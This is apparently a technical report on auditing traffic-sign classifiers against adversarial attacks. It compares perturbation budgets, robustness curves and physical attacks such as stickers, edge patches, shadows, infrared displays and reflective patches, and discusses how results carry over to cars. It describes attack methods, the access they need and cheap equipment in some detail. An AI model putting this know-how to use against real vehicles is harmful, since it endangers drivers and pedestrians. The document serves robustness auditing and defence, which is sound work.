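Saving an attacked image as an ordinary file rounds each value to a whole level, which shifts it by at most half a level. This is negligible for a budget of 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1, which equals 76.5 levels, but rounding can erase smaller changes. If the budget is 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 255, every altered value rounds back to the original. The same happens with an L2 budget of 0.3 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image.

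Rounding can also push a saved image slightly over budget. A budget of 0.03 is 7.65 levels, and a value that has moved by the full amount rounds to 8 levels, or 0.0314. Choosing a whole number of levels, such as 8/255, avoids the problem, which is a practical reason to write budgets as fractions of 255.

Coarser rounding has a larger effect. In *Evasion Attacks*, reducing the number of brightness levels in already attacked digit images raised accuracy from 32.47% to 46.56% at a budget of 0.15. A camera system that compresses or rounds its crops could weaken a stored attack in the same way. An adaptive attack would probably regain much of the lost effectiveness.

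### The norm and the size of the image

The same classifiers can rank in opposite orders under two otherwise similar budgets. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks* runs 20 steps of PGD against two undefended models, the small sign classifier and a face-recognition network with images of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Attack | Signs, 32 by 32 | Faces, 224 by 224 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.69% | 98.94% |
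| L-infinity, 4 levels | 61.58% | 1.70% |
| L2, budget 1.0 | 25.78% | 70.85% |

The sign classifier looks far more robust than the face network under L-infinity, but far less robust under L2. The difference in image size would produce this pattern, though it may not be the only cause, because the networks and tasks also differ. The face network's images have 49 times as many values. An L-infinity budget lets the attack change every value by the full amount, whereas the same L2 budget, spread evenly, allows only a seventh as much change per value as in the smaller sign images.

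An L2 budget copied from a paper is only meaningful at that paper's image size. If the audit rule sets an L2 budget, a supplier may be able to raise the classifier's score by feeding it larger crops, even though the sign, the camera and the attacker are the same. Scaling the budget with the square root of the number of values in the image would be fairer, because an evenly spread change would then have the same strength at every size. A budget of 0.3 at 32 by 32 pixels would become 2.1 at 224 by 224.

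### When the type of test decides the answer

Berghoff and colleagues, from BSI and the Zurich company LatticeFlow, provide the clearest evidence from German signs. They ran the same series of tests on two GTSRB classifiers. The smaller network took images of 32 by 32 pixels and had an accuracy of 97.4%. The larger one, which was pre-trained on ImageNet, took images of 299 by 299 pixels and had an accuracy of 99.0%. The test scores exclude images that were already misclassified before the test.

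| Test | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Change of hue | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Rotation | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Random noise | 95.5% | 98.8% |
| Brightness, whole image | 93.9% | 96.6% |
| Rescaling | 89.0% | 96.9% |
| A limited number of pixels (L0) | 61.3% | 96.8% |
| Brightness, varying across the image | 37.4% | 56.1% |
| All pixels slightly (L-infinity) | 53.5% | 2.1% |
| One sticker | 33.8% | 27.2% |

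The larger network wins seven of the nine tests, but a buyer who saw only the L-infinity test would reject it. The researchers accounted for the difference in resolution when they set up the tests, so resolution probably does not fully explain the contrast between the two pixel norms. The networks also differ in size and pre-training, and the study does not separate the effects of these differences.

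The two brightness tests differ only in whether the whole image changes by the same amount. When some parts could grow brighter while others grew darker, as when a tree shades half a sign, the smaller network's score fell from 93.9% to 37.4%. Auditors could report the result of either test as "robust to brightness".

The sticker scores are low for a generic sticker. But an image failed if the classifier got any of the variations wrong, and testing enough variations begins to resemble an attack. A designed pattern would presumably cause more errors.

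An auditor cannot calculate the score for combined changes from the separate scores and has to run the combined test. If failures under shifting (94.7% robust) and rescaling (93.0%) were unrelated, about 88.1% of images would withstand each change separately. Only 85.5% withstood the combination, so some images that withstood either change alone failed under both. For rotation (96.1%) and blur (96.9%), the same calculation gives 93.1%, close to the measured 93.5%.

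We can't tell from these figures how severe the German audit's attack was, because the paper leaves the exact strengths of its tests to a separate technical report. The L-infinity score of 2.1% is far lower than the audit's 21%, but the two attacks may have had very different budgets.

### Curves instead of a single budget

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed replacing the score at a single budget with a curve across all budgets. For each budget, the curve shows the share of images for which some change within that budget makes the classifier wrong. Subtracting that share from 100% gives the worst-case accuracy. In practice, researchers run an attack at many budgets, so the accuracy they measure is only an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy.

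*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks* gives five points on such a curve for each of five traffic-sign networks. One network was trained normally, and the other four were trained on attacked images with changes of up to 4, 8, 16 or 32 levels. All five were tested against 20 steps of PGD with an L-infinity budget.

| Training | No attack | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
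| Ordinary | 98.69% | 89.54% | 61.58% | 24.65% | 5.14% |
| Against 4 levels | 99.13% | 96.95% | 91.90% | 56.53% | 12.02% |
| Against 8 levels | 98.72% | 96.68% | 93.64% | 76.22% | 28.13% |
| Against 16 levels | 96.95% | 95.03% | 92.51% | 86.76% | 54.01% |
| Against 32 levels | 65.63% | 53.83% | 50.78% | 46.08% | 36.49% |

A different network ranks first at each budget of 2, 4 and 8 levels. The leads at 2 and 4 levels are small enough to be due to chance, but the gap at 8 levels is not. At 8 levels, the network trained against 16 levels is 30 points ahead of the one trained against 4, although it was about two points behind at 2 levels. With a threshold of 90%, three networks pass at 4 levels and none at 8. An auditor could therefore decide whether those three pass by choosing between 4 and 8 levels, both of which researchers regularly use.

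Risse and colleagues found similar reversals on CIFAR-10. With one training method, the classifier still got 62% of the images right at 1/255, compared with 57% for another method, but at 8/255 the first had fallen to 8% and the second was still at 27%. They also proved that testing at a few budgets cannot rule out such reversals. For any two separate sets of budgets, there are data and two classifiers for which the first classifier is more accurate under attack at every budget in one set and the second is more accurate at every budget in the other.

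Curves can also show that a developer has trained for the test. Risse and colleagues saw the slope of some curves change at about the budget used in training, possibly because training had pushed the point of failure just beyond it. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) likewise describes robustness as "highly budget-specific". If a rule specified 8/255 as the only budget, a supplier could build a classifier that scores very well there but collapses at 9/255, and only a curve would show the sharp drop.

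Scores for a single budget are common. Of 22 papers from leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020 that Risse and colleagues examined, 12 gave results for only one budget. A single number is easier to print in a table and to compare with a threshold. An audit can keep that convenience by basing its verdict on one fixed budget and also publishing the full curve of results across budgets.

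A curve of accuracy against budget also helps check the attack. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so the true accuracy under attack cannot rise as the budget grows. If the measured accuracy rises, the attack's search has failed at one or more budgets. A flat stretch, like the identical scores at 0.20 and 0.30 for the American signs, is a reason to check the step size.

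### Which errors count

The network trained against 32 levels shows why the treatment of images that were already wrong matters. At a budget of 8 levels it gets 46.08% of all images right, compared with 56.53% for the network trained against 4 levels, so it appears less robust. But it was right on only 65.63% of the images to begin with. If the auditor leaves out the images that each network got wrong before the attack, as Berghoff and colleagues did, the scores become roughly 70% and 57%, and the order reverses. (This assumes that the attack did not correct any errors by accident.)

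The second way of counting is useful for studying how an attack works because it separates errors caused by the attack from ordinary mistakes. It is a poor choice for a pass threshold because a classifier that gets few images right can still score well if those few answers are hard to change, and such a classifier is no use to a driver. A supplier could also raise the score by training a network that gets all the difficult images wrong. The safest rule is to count every image and report the ordinary accuracy next to the accuracy under attack.

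Weighting errors by the harm they could do can also change the ranking. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* sorts confusions between GTSRB signs into three levels of severity, and the most serious level includes reading a 30 km/h limit as 80. Under PGD with a budget of 0.03, VGG16 classified 56.77% of 6,315 images correctly and EfficientNetB0 classified 55.47% correctly. EfficientNetB0 made about 80 more errors overall, but only 118 of the most serious ones, compared with 195 for VGG16. At a budget of 0.05, the two networks were almost equally accurate, but VGG16 made 310 of the most serious errors and EfficientNetB0 made 169.

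Under the same attack, one network thus does best on accuracy and another on severity. However, the severity ratings are a matter of judgement. The study rates misreading a stop sign as a warning sign as harmless. Many road-safety experts would dispute this, because a car that misses a stop sign may drive into crossing traffic. An audit that weights errors by severity needs to justify the weights as thoroughly as the threshold.

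### The smallest change for each image

Minimum-distance attacks can give the whole curve of accuracy against budget with one search per image. Suppose five correctly classified images need changes of 1, 3, 3, 6 and 12 levels before they are misclassified. At a budget of 2 levels, four of the five are still classified correctly, so accuracy is 80%. It falls to 40% at 4 levels and 20% at 8. The auditor can also see which signs fail at the smallest budgets.

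The average distance, 5 levels in this example, is less useful than the list of individual distances because a single very robust image can raise it a great deal. Four images that fail at 1 level and one that fails at 46 average 10 levels, which is a better score than that of five images that all fail at 8. The change that 90% of the images can withstand is a better pass threshold. It is a single number in brightness levels, equal to the budget at which the curve crosses 90%.

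To measure how small a change can fool the classifier, an auditor needs software that searches for small changes. Siedel and colleagues found that the PGD attacks in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a popular library, continue after the label changes and use the full budget. The distances an auditor measures from their output will therefore mostly match the budget. The library also has a function meant to stop attacks early, but in their tests it worked only with a repeated version of FGSM, and even then the changes were larger than necessary.

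The size of the smallest successful change also depends on how many sign types the classifier distinguishes. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) plots this size for GTSRB images in both L2 and L-infinity, but each of its networks distinguished only two of six selected sign types. The researchers chose visually distinct signs and expected these easier tasks to make the networks more robust. A classifier for all 43 types has to separate much more similar signs, such as 30 and 80 km/h. Smaller changes will probably fool it, so an auditor has to measure their size on the complete classifier.

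## How physical changes to a sign are designed and tested

The German audit team considered physical attacks a larger threat than PGD. These attacks need a different kind of search and budget because the same change to a sign produces different pixels in every camera frame.

### Why pixel changes rarely survive

An attacker might compute a PGD pattern on a 32 by 32 pixel crop of a stop sign and print it at full size. On a sign 76 cm across, each pixel of the pattern becomes a square of about 2.4 cm. When the car is far enough away for the sign to fill only 16 by 16 pixels, each camera pixel averages four squares. If two are 8 levels brighter than the original sign and two are 8 levels darker, the changes cancel out. Viewing the sign at an angle, or shifting the crop by half a square, weakens the pattern in a similar way.

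*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes further obstacles. Printers reproduce colours imperfectly, and a camera may not register a very small change. Digital attacks also tend to alter the whole picture, including the trees and sky behind the sign, which cannot be done by changing the sign alone. A large black sticker avoids most of these problems because it stays black from every distance at which the sign is legible.

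### Optimising over many views

Eykholt's team is the usual starting point for attacks on real road signs. Its method, RP2, searches for one change d that works across many views of the same sign. In slightly simplified notation, it minimises

average over views v of L(f(x_v + T_v(M·d)), t) + λ‖M·d‖ + N(d).

The first term is expectation over transformation (EOT). Here x_v is the sign in view v, t is the wrong label the attacker wants, and L is the loss for that label. T_v moves, tilts and shrinks the change in the same way as the sign. A low average loss means the classifier tends to give the wrong label from many positions. In an invented example, one sticker has a loss of 0.1 in the first of four views and 3 in the others, while a second sticker has a loss of 0.7 in all four. The first sticker is better in the first view, but the second scores better under EOT because its average loss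 is 0.7, against about 2.3 for the first.

The mask M contains ones where the sign may change and zeros everywhere else. It keeps the change off the background and can shape it like graffiti. Because the mask's position affected the results, the researchers first ran the search over the whole sign to find its most sensitive areas.

The size penalty, λ‖M·d‖, discourages large changes, and a higher λ gives a fainter pattern. Woitschek and Schneider instead penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. For example, a row of four pixels with changes of 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.6 has one jump and a penalty of 0.6, while changes of 0, 0.6, 0 and 0.6 have the same L2 norm but three jumps and a penalty of 1.8. This penalty favours solid blocks over speckle, and blocks also remain visible from farther away.

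N(d) penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies together the distances from that colour to all printable colours. If a printer had only two greys, 0.1 and 0.9, a pattern value of 0.5 would get a penalty of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and a value of 0.9 would get a penalty of 0.

Anish Athalye and colleagues, who developed EOT at about the same time, used only simulated transformations. Eykholt and colleagues added photographs of real signs from different distances and angles because simulations can miss physical effects. Later studies differ widely in the views they simulate. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) allow perspective changes of up to 35 degrees, rotations of up to 6 degrees, lightness changes of up to 20%, motion blur, and signs as small as 18 by 18 pixels. *The Outline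 of Deception*, the study of patches along a sign's edge, uses four random views per step, with rotations of up to 15 degrees and scale changes of up to 10%, and does not list blur.

These ranges are attack settings, like the number of PGD steps. If an auditor optimises a sticker over a narrow range of distances and then tests it from farther away, the classifier's good score may only mean that the sticker was not optimised for that distance.

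### Posters and stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt's team tested two small classifiers with full access to their weights. LISA-CNN distinguished 17 types of American signs with 91% accuracy. GTSRB-CNN, trained on German signs but with American stop signs in place of the German ones, had 95.7% accuracy. For the stationary tests, the team photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres away and up to 60 degrees to the side.

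LISA-CNN classified a full-size poster of a subtly altered stop sign as a 45 mph limit from all 15 positions. Black and white stickers in an abstract arrangement on a real stop sign also had a 100% success rate, while stickers shaped like graffiti had a 67% success rate. GTSRB-CNN classified a stop sign with abstract stickers as an 80 km/h limit from 12 of the 15 positions (80%).

For the drive-by tests, the team filmed the sign with a smartphone from a car, starting about 76 metres away and driving at up to 32 km/h, and classified every tenth frame. The poster fooled LISA-CNN in all of these frames, and the abstract stickers fooled it in 84.8%. The stickers made for GTSRB-CNN fooled that classifier in 87.5%. Classifying every fifteenth frame instead made no significant difference.

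A photograph of the altered sign counted only if the classifier labelled the clean sign correctly from the same distance and angle. The researchers cropped every image by hand to match the pictures used in the search. When they cropped less exactly, the abstract stickers produced the chosen label in about 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, and any wrong label in 90% and 100% respectively. A detector in a car also produces imperfect crops, so these figures are probably a better guide to performance in a car than the headline rates, but they don't measure whether a detector would find the sign.

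### How much access does the attacker need?

In ZF's feasibility study, first published in 2021, Woitschek and Schneider compared different levels of attacker access on the same task. Each attack aimed to make a GTSRB classifier with over 99.9% accuracy misclassify a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit. The researchers applied each finished pattern to a sign image and then generated 1,000 random views with changes of angle, scale, colour and background noise. They did not print any of the patterns, so they tested resistance to simulated conditions only.

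| Attacker's access | Read as 60, pattern unrestricted | Read as 60, less visible pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 98.2% | 76.4% |
| Scores for all signs | 92.7% | 65.6% |
| Final label only | 90.6% | 61.2% |
| Final label, used to train a copy of the classifier | 95.8% | 70.6% |
| None, black rectangles placed by hand | Not tested | 46.9% |

The copy in the fourth row had the same architecture as the target, which an attacker would not normally know. A copy with a different architecture and random photographs of other objects as its starting data still gave 94.8% without restrictions and 56.3% with the less visible pattern.

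Without access to the classifier's internals, the attacker lost little accuracy but needed far more queries. To estimate one gradient from labels alone, the strongest version of the attack compared 2,000 pairs of noisy images and estimated each image's loss from 50 further noisy copies. A single step therefore took 200,000 queries, which would take more than two days on a car that classifies one image per second. Training a copy of the classifier is much more realistic if the attacker can obtain labels for a modest set of images.

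Despite their 47% result, the hand-placed rectangles deserve attention because the classifier recognised the stop sign in only 18.9% of views with them, almost the same as the 18.1% for the less visible white-box pattern. The researchers chose the positions after looking at the optimised patterns. For an audit that counts any wrong answer, the full search gained about one percentage point over a few black rectangles, but it gained much more when the attacker wanted a particular label.

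### A patch around the edge

Most stickers cover letters or numerals, where drivers look. *The Outline of Deception*, from December 2025, confines the change to a ring along the sign's border. The ring's width is 4% of the image's shorter side, and the ring covers less than 10% of the image on average. A wider ring fooled the classifier more often but hid more of the sign.

The study tested four classifiers for Chinese signs and counted any wrong label as a successful attack. When the attacker had full access to the classifier, the best digital success rates were between 80% and 92%. The researchers then printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight on and from 15 degrees to either side. All four classifiers classified the unaltered prints correctly. The patches made for the study's own version of GTSRB-CNN fooled it in 78.3% of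 cases and the other three classifiers in 43% to 52%.

The attack succeeded less often as distance increased, and the test distances correspond to short distances on the road. A sign printed across the 21 cm width of an A4 sheet looks about as large at 1.5 metres as a 60 cm road sign does at 4 metres, and a car has to read signs from much further away. The test is reasonable evidence that the pattern survives printing and photography, but weak evidence about how it would affect an approaching car.

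### Shadows, projected light and reflective patches

*Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) sorts light attacks into infrared spots, laser lines, artificial shadows and projected graffiti. A shadow needs no special equipment and looks ordinary. In 2022, Yiqi Zhong and colleagues reported success rates of 98.23% on LISA and 90.47% on GTSRB with simulated shadows, and over 95% with a moving camera in real scenes. *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) describes the shadow attack as black-box and mentions another attack that uses fallen leaves. Trees also cast shadows on signs, so it is difficult for an auditor to distinguish an attack from a natural accident.

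People cannot see infrared light, but cameras without a suitable filter can. *Invisible Reflections* (2024) used infrared lasers to exploit this difference. According to Zimmer and colleagues, earlier infrared methods could make a classifier give a wrong answer but could not control which one, so they projected a more detailed pattern to produce a specific one. Their search for a pattern needs the classifier's scores but not its weights, and the equipment costs less than 50 dollars.

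In simulation on GTSRB signs, the infrared attack could turn other speed limits into the highest one in up to 99.9% of cases, but a stop sign into a speed limit in at most 76%. Bright surroundings weakened the attack, and the rate for stop signs dropped to 15% at one of the brightest settings. In physical tests, the success rate reached 100% under the best condition, including from a car moving at up to 30 km/h. Unusually, the attack succeeded more often under real infrared light than in simulation. It always succeeded on photographs of signs under real light, compared with 88% to 94% under simulated light.

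Kühr and colleagues published the most detailed light experiment in June 2026. They put their rotating infrared display in front of a real stop sign and a real 30 km/h sign and filmed for 30 seconds from each of four distances between 5 and 20 metres. They tested 12 networks and measured the share of frames that each one misclassified. To check whether the display caused errors simply by blocking part of the sign, they also filmed with it mounted but switched off. The two main networks then read nearly every frame correctly.

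The display made a ResNet-50 trained on GTSRB misread the stop sign in at least 99.7% of frames at every distance. Against the 30 km/h sign, it succeeded in only 3% to 17% of frames at 5 metres, depending on the pattern shown, but in 96% to 100% at 15 metres. At night, with car headlights on the sign, it succeeded in every frame at all four distances. A larger network trained on GTSRB, ConvNeXt base, misread the stop sign in at most about 22% of frames at any distance, but a version trained on ImageNet misread it in nearly every frame at 15 and 20 metres. An infrared filter on the camera stopped the attack completely in the test, so an auditor should check for one before spending days on the rest of the attack test.

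*Trapped by Their Own Light* (2025) used black-box optimisation to find reflective patches that send headlight beams back towards the car and change how the sign looks to the camera at night. It reports a success rate of at least 93.4% in moving tests at 35 metres. A result at that distance is more useful than one at 5 metres because the car still has time to act on the wrong reading. Polarising filters on the signs prevented at least 75% of the attacks with one type of patch, but road authorities, not carmakers, would decide whether to fit them.

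In *ITPATCH*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) applied fluorescent ink that glows when the attacker shines ultraviolet light on it. They report 98.31% success in low light. Like the infrared display, the ink lets an attacker choose which vehicle to target, whereas an ordinary sticker affects every susceptible car that passes.

| Type | What changes | How long it lasts | Access used | What people may see |
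|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full poster | The whole face of the sign | Until removed | Weights | Slightly odd colours |
| Stickers | Parts of the face | Until removed | Weights, or labels only | Apparent graffiti |
| Edge patch | A ring at the border | Until removed | Weights | An unusual border |
| Shadow | Brightness of one area | While the light and the object stay in place | Outputs | An ordinary shadow |
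| Projected infrared | Light reflected by the sign | While switched on | Scores | No pattern |
| Infrared display | Light from a device in front of the sign | While switched on | Outputs | A small device |
| Reflective patch | Appearance under headlights | Until removed, but works only when lit | Outputs | A nearly normal sign |

The access column shows the model access used in each experiment, which is not always what that type of attack requires. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists most sticker methods for sign recognition as white-box and the projection, laser and shadow methods as black-box. Some newer sticker methods, such as GRAPHITE, need only the classifier's predicted labels.

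### What replaces epsilon

A black sticker can change a white pixel by nearly the full 255 levels, which exceeds an L-infinity budget of 0.3 of that range. An L0 budget, which limits the number of changed pixels, suits stickers better but ignores how those pixels are arranged. A thousand scattered dots can have the same L0 size as one compact square, although only the square is easy to stick on a sign.

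The area covered is the usual substitute, but a larger object is not always a stronger attack. The table gives the share of frames in which ResNet-50 misclassified the 30 km/h sign with displays of different sizes, all showing a full circle. Areas are calculated for a sign 60 cm across.

| Diameter | Share of sign | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 3% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
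| 15 cm | 6% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 cm | 11% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 cm | 25% | 3% | 77% | 100% | 56% |

The largest display did worse than the 20 cm one at three of the four distances, which may be partly because the displays were not all in the same position. A thorough digital attack cannot get weaker as ε grows, but the same is true of a physical attack with a growing area limit only if the auditor searches every size up to the limit instead of testing one object of the maximum size.

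The position of a change can matter more than its area. When Kühr and colleagues moved the 30 cm display away from the most sensitive part of the stop sign, the attack's success rate against ResNet-50 at 5 metres fell from 100% to about 1%. At 20 metres it was 100% in both positions. A budget that gives only the area does not distinguish between the two positions.

The number of separate elements determines how hard the search is. *Search-Based Robustness Testing for traffic sign classifiers*, a student project at the Technical University of Munich, looks for the smallest rectangular sticker that causes an error on a GTSRB image. This is the physical counterpart of a minimum-distance attack. A 32 by 32 grid has 278,784 possible rectangles per colour, which a computer can check one by one, but two rectangles give almost 39 billion combinations. The students could guarantee the best solution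 only for one sticker, so if a classifier passed a test with several stickers, that result would again depend on the quality of the search.

A test also needs to set limits on colour, because colour can affect whether an attack succeeds. Kühr and colleagues built a visible-light version of their display and tested it on the stop sign. Blue, cyan and magenta circles succeeded in every frame at all distances and brightness settings. A yellow circle never succeeded at 5 or 15 metres, so an auditor who chose yellow could have recorded a pass.

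Finally, the budget should state the distances over which the error must persist, the light conditions, and how long the change stays in place. A car at 50 km/h covers the stretch from 35 to 10 metres before a sign in 1.8 seconds. If the classifier reads the sign correctly at 5 metres, the danger depends on what the car did in the meantime. A usable physical budget might therefore allow up to two black or white rectangles anywhere on the sign's face, together covering at most 10% of it, and require the error to persist from 40 to 5 metres in daylight. This description is longer than "0.3", but another laboratory could use it to run the same test.

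### Do people notice?

Physical tests also need a way to check that people still recognise the sign. Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers to look like graffiti, which they expected people to ignore, but they did not test this on drivers.

Other studies use image-similarity formulas. In *The Outline of Deception*, the edge patch scores 0.929 on a structural similarity index where 1 means identical images. An older method that places a conspicuous square on the sign scores 0.959, because the square covers only 3.5% of the image and leaves the rest unchanged. This kind of index is a poor substitute for asking people, since the square scores higher even though the edge patch was designed to avoid such conspicuous changes.

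*Trapped by Their Own Light* reports a user study in which its reflective patches received nearly the same stealthiness scores as unaltered signs, and at least 1.9 times the scores of earlier patch attacks. An audit could use a similar test, but it should first ask participants to name the sign after a brief look, as a driver would, and only then ask whether anything seemed wrong. A sticker that everyone notices is still dangerous if no one removes it before the next car arrives. A sticker that also makes people misread the sign is closer to ordinary vandalism than to an attack on the classifier. The sample size matters too, because if none of 30 participants notices a patch, the true share who would notice could still be as high as 10%.

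### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

| Study and change | Views | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, stickers, LISA-CNN | Drive-by from 76 m, every tenth frame | Chosen label | 84.8% |
| Woitschek and Schneider, less visible pattern | 1,000 simulated views | Chosen label | 76.4% |
| *The Outline of Deception*, edge patch | A4 prints at 0.5 to 1.5 m | Any wrong label | 78.3% |
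| Kühr and colleagues, 15 cm display, ResNet-50 | Drive-by from 30 m, five runs | Any wrong label | 28% to 64% |

The gap of 20 points or more between stickers and infrared light does not show that stickers work better, because the tests used different classifiers, distances, speeds and definitions of success. Even within the experiment by Eykholt's team, the choice of positions could have changed the reported success rate to anything from 20% to 100% for the same stickers on the same sign. The graffiti stickers worked from 10 of 15 positions overall (67%), but from only one of five at 1.5 metres (20%) and from all seven at 4.6 metres or more (100%).

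The success rate depends on whether an attack must produce a specific wrong answer or any wrong answer counts. The team also altered the arrow on a right-turn sign to make the classifier read it as a stop sign. This succeeded from 11 of 15 positions, or 73%. From the other four, the classifier gave a different wrong answer, so the untargeted success rate for the same photographs was 100%.

In a drive-by test, the car's starting point and speed determine how much each distance counts towards the average success rate. When a car approaches from 30 metres at a steady speed, two-thirds of the frames are filmed from more than 10 metres away. Close views make up a larger share if the car slows down before the sign. The 15 cm infrared display often failed at 5 metres in the stationary tests, so its drive-by success rate would probably have been lower if filming had started at 10 metres.

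Counting the frames a car misreads is also different from counting the approaches to a sign on which the attack succeeds. The next table uses the five drives by Kühr and colleagues and assumes that a car accepts the wrong reading if it misreads more than half of the frames in a drive.

| Network | Average share of frames misread | Drives with most frames misread |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt small | 82% | 5 of 5 |
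| ResNet-50 | 45% | 2 of 5 |
| ConvNeXt base | 39% | 1 of 5 |

When success is counted per approach instead of per frame, the success rate rises from 82% to 100% for ConvNeXt small but falls from 39% to 20% for ConvNeXt base. Real cars may combine frames differently, and the commercial systems that Wang and colleagues studied appear to store signs they have already detected. ResNet-50 misclassified 28% of frames in one run and 64% in another with the same sign, display and route, so a single drive is not enough to support a conclusion.

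### Patches on real road images

Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues, in *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions*, point out that researchers had not compared sticker attacks on several network architectures in one standard set-up. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) recommends testing new attacks on a broader range of classifiers. Many studies still rely on small networks like LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, and the results may be weak evidence of how attacks affect modern networks.

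Outdoor tests are expensive to repeat for every classifier, and pasting a flat patch onto a clean picture of a sign is too artificial. The REAP benchmark, which Nabeel Hingun, Chawin Sitawarin and colleagues published in 2022, instead uses digital patches on over 14,000 signs in real street photographs. Each sign has data on its angle and lighting, so software can tilt and shade the patch to match the scene. Every laboratory can then test the same patch on the same signs. The team found that patches were less effective than earlier work had suggested, and that success in simpler simulations did not predict success on these images.

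REAP's photographs show separate scenes, whereas a driver sees one sign from a continuous series of positions. *AdvScene* (2026) reconstructs real scenes digitally and moves the camera through them while the patch stays the same. It argues that EOT improves the design of a patch but does not determine how to evaluate it. Recomputing the patch for each view would give the attacker an impossible advantage, since nobody can replace a sticker between two frames. Testing on only a few photographs can miss the distance at which the patch fails. An auditor could use such a reconstruction to find the distances and angles at which a classifier is weakest, then check those with a printed patch on a real sign.

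## Whether classifier results carry over to real vehicles

Tests with photographs and reconstructed scenes show how a classifier classifies a sign, but a car processes that output in several more steps before it displays a speed limit or brakes. Some of these steps can stop an attack, and others can prolong a brief error. In the few tests on production cars, results ranged from almost no effect to almost certain success for the attack.

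### From a misread crop to a wrong action

The detector has to find a sign before the classifier can identify it, so if the detector misses the sign, a pattern designed against the classifier never reaches the classifier. Researchers who study whole systems distinguish hiding attacks, which make the car miss a real sign, from appearing attacks, which make it report a sign that isn't there. An attack that makes the car read a 30 limit as an 80 is both, since the car misses the real 30 sign and reports an 80 sign that isn't there.

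A tracker then links the detections of one sign across many frames. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes a common rule by which the tracker accepts an object only after H consecutive detections and drops it only after R consecutive misses. Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, uses H = 4 and R = 6, while one research system uses H = 4 and R = 40, so under either setting a single bad frame neither adds nor removes a tracked object.

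Many cars also keep a sign's reading after the sign has left the camera's view. A display of the current speed limit would be of little use otherwise, but the cars keep wrong readings too.

Digital maps can help compensate for some sign-recognition errors. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe maps that include traffic signs among their fixed objects, and a car with such a map could stop at a junction even if somebody had hidden the stop sign. The map helps less with speed limits in Europe, because the sign takes precedence over the map.

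The software can also reject implausible readings. In a 2020 demonstration, a Tesla accepted a limit of 85 mph, which The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020) described as uncommon. Other checks filter out suspicious images. Atif and colleagues found that these filters discard a large share of the images a classifier would misread, along with some it would have read correctly.

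A filter meant to block attacks can be unusable if it also stops the detector from finding genuine signs. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several filters against their own attack. NutNet cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs. NAPGuard preserved 97% of genuine detections, but the attack still succeeded 83% of the time.

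In cars that only display the sign, the driver is the last safeguard. Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above* describes a drone that projected a false speed limit onto a building beside a narrow street. The Mobileye camera system in a passing Renault changed the displayed limit from 30 to 90 km/h. The system did not control the accelerator, so the false reading would not have endangered a driver who ignored it.

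### What agreement over several frames changes

Suppose a car accepts a speed limit only when four consecutive frames agree, and an attack produces the chosen wrong limit in 60% of frames. If the frames are independent, four given frames are all wrong with probability 0.6⁴, or 13%. But at 20 frames a second, one second contains 17 overlapping groups of four, and the chance that at least one group is entirely wrong is 72%.

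| Wrong frames | Four particular frames | Any four in a row out of 20 | All 20 frames linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8% | 10% | 30% |
| 60% | 13% | 72% | 60% |
| 90% | 66% | 99.9% | 90% |

The last column shows the opposite extreme from independence, in which the car reads either every frame of an approach wrongly or every frame correctly. The last two columns show that assuming independence makes the weak attack look weaker, and the strong attack stronger, than if the frames were linked.

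Treating frames as independent causes a much larger error for a hiding attack on a sign that the car is already tracking. If the detector misses the sign in 60% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance of missing it in six particular frames in a row is 4.7%, and for 40 frames it is about one in 750 million. If the frames are fully correlated, both chances are 60%.

Classifier results on consecutive frames from a real drive are closer to dependent than to independent, because the frames show the same sticker in the same light from nearly the same angle. At 50 km/h, a car moves only about 70 cm between frames taken a twentieth of a second apart. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines et al., 2019) reports the same dependence between whole drives. The printed signs that fooled the car did so on almost every lap, at different speeds and times of day,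 while the others kept failing. An auditor who multiplies per-frame rates will therefore get a precise-looking number that is a poor guide to how the car behaves. It is better to run recorded approaches to a sign through the tracker and count how many end in a wrong reading.

### High success rates without a missed stop sign

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested the same attacks on detectors alone and in simulated driving. They printed full-size stop signs with patches from published hiding attacks, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detectors missed the signs. They then fed these miss rates into a driving simulator with a tracker, Apollo's route planner and realistic braking. The simulated car approached the sign ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

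The most effective attack made its detector miss the sign in 71.2% of cases on average, but in the simulator, no attack made the car cross the stop line.

The detection rates for the unaltered sign explain a large part of this. The rates for the detector with the 71.2% result are listed below, converted to misses.

| Distance | Ordinary sign missed | Attacked sign missed |
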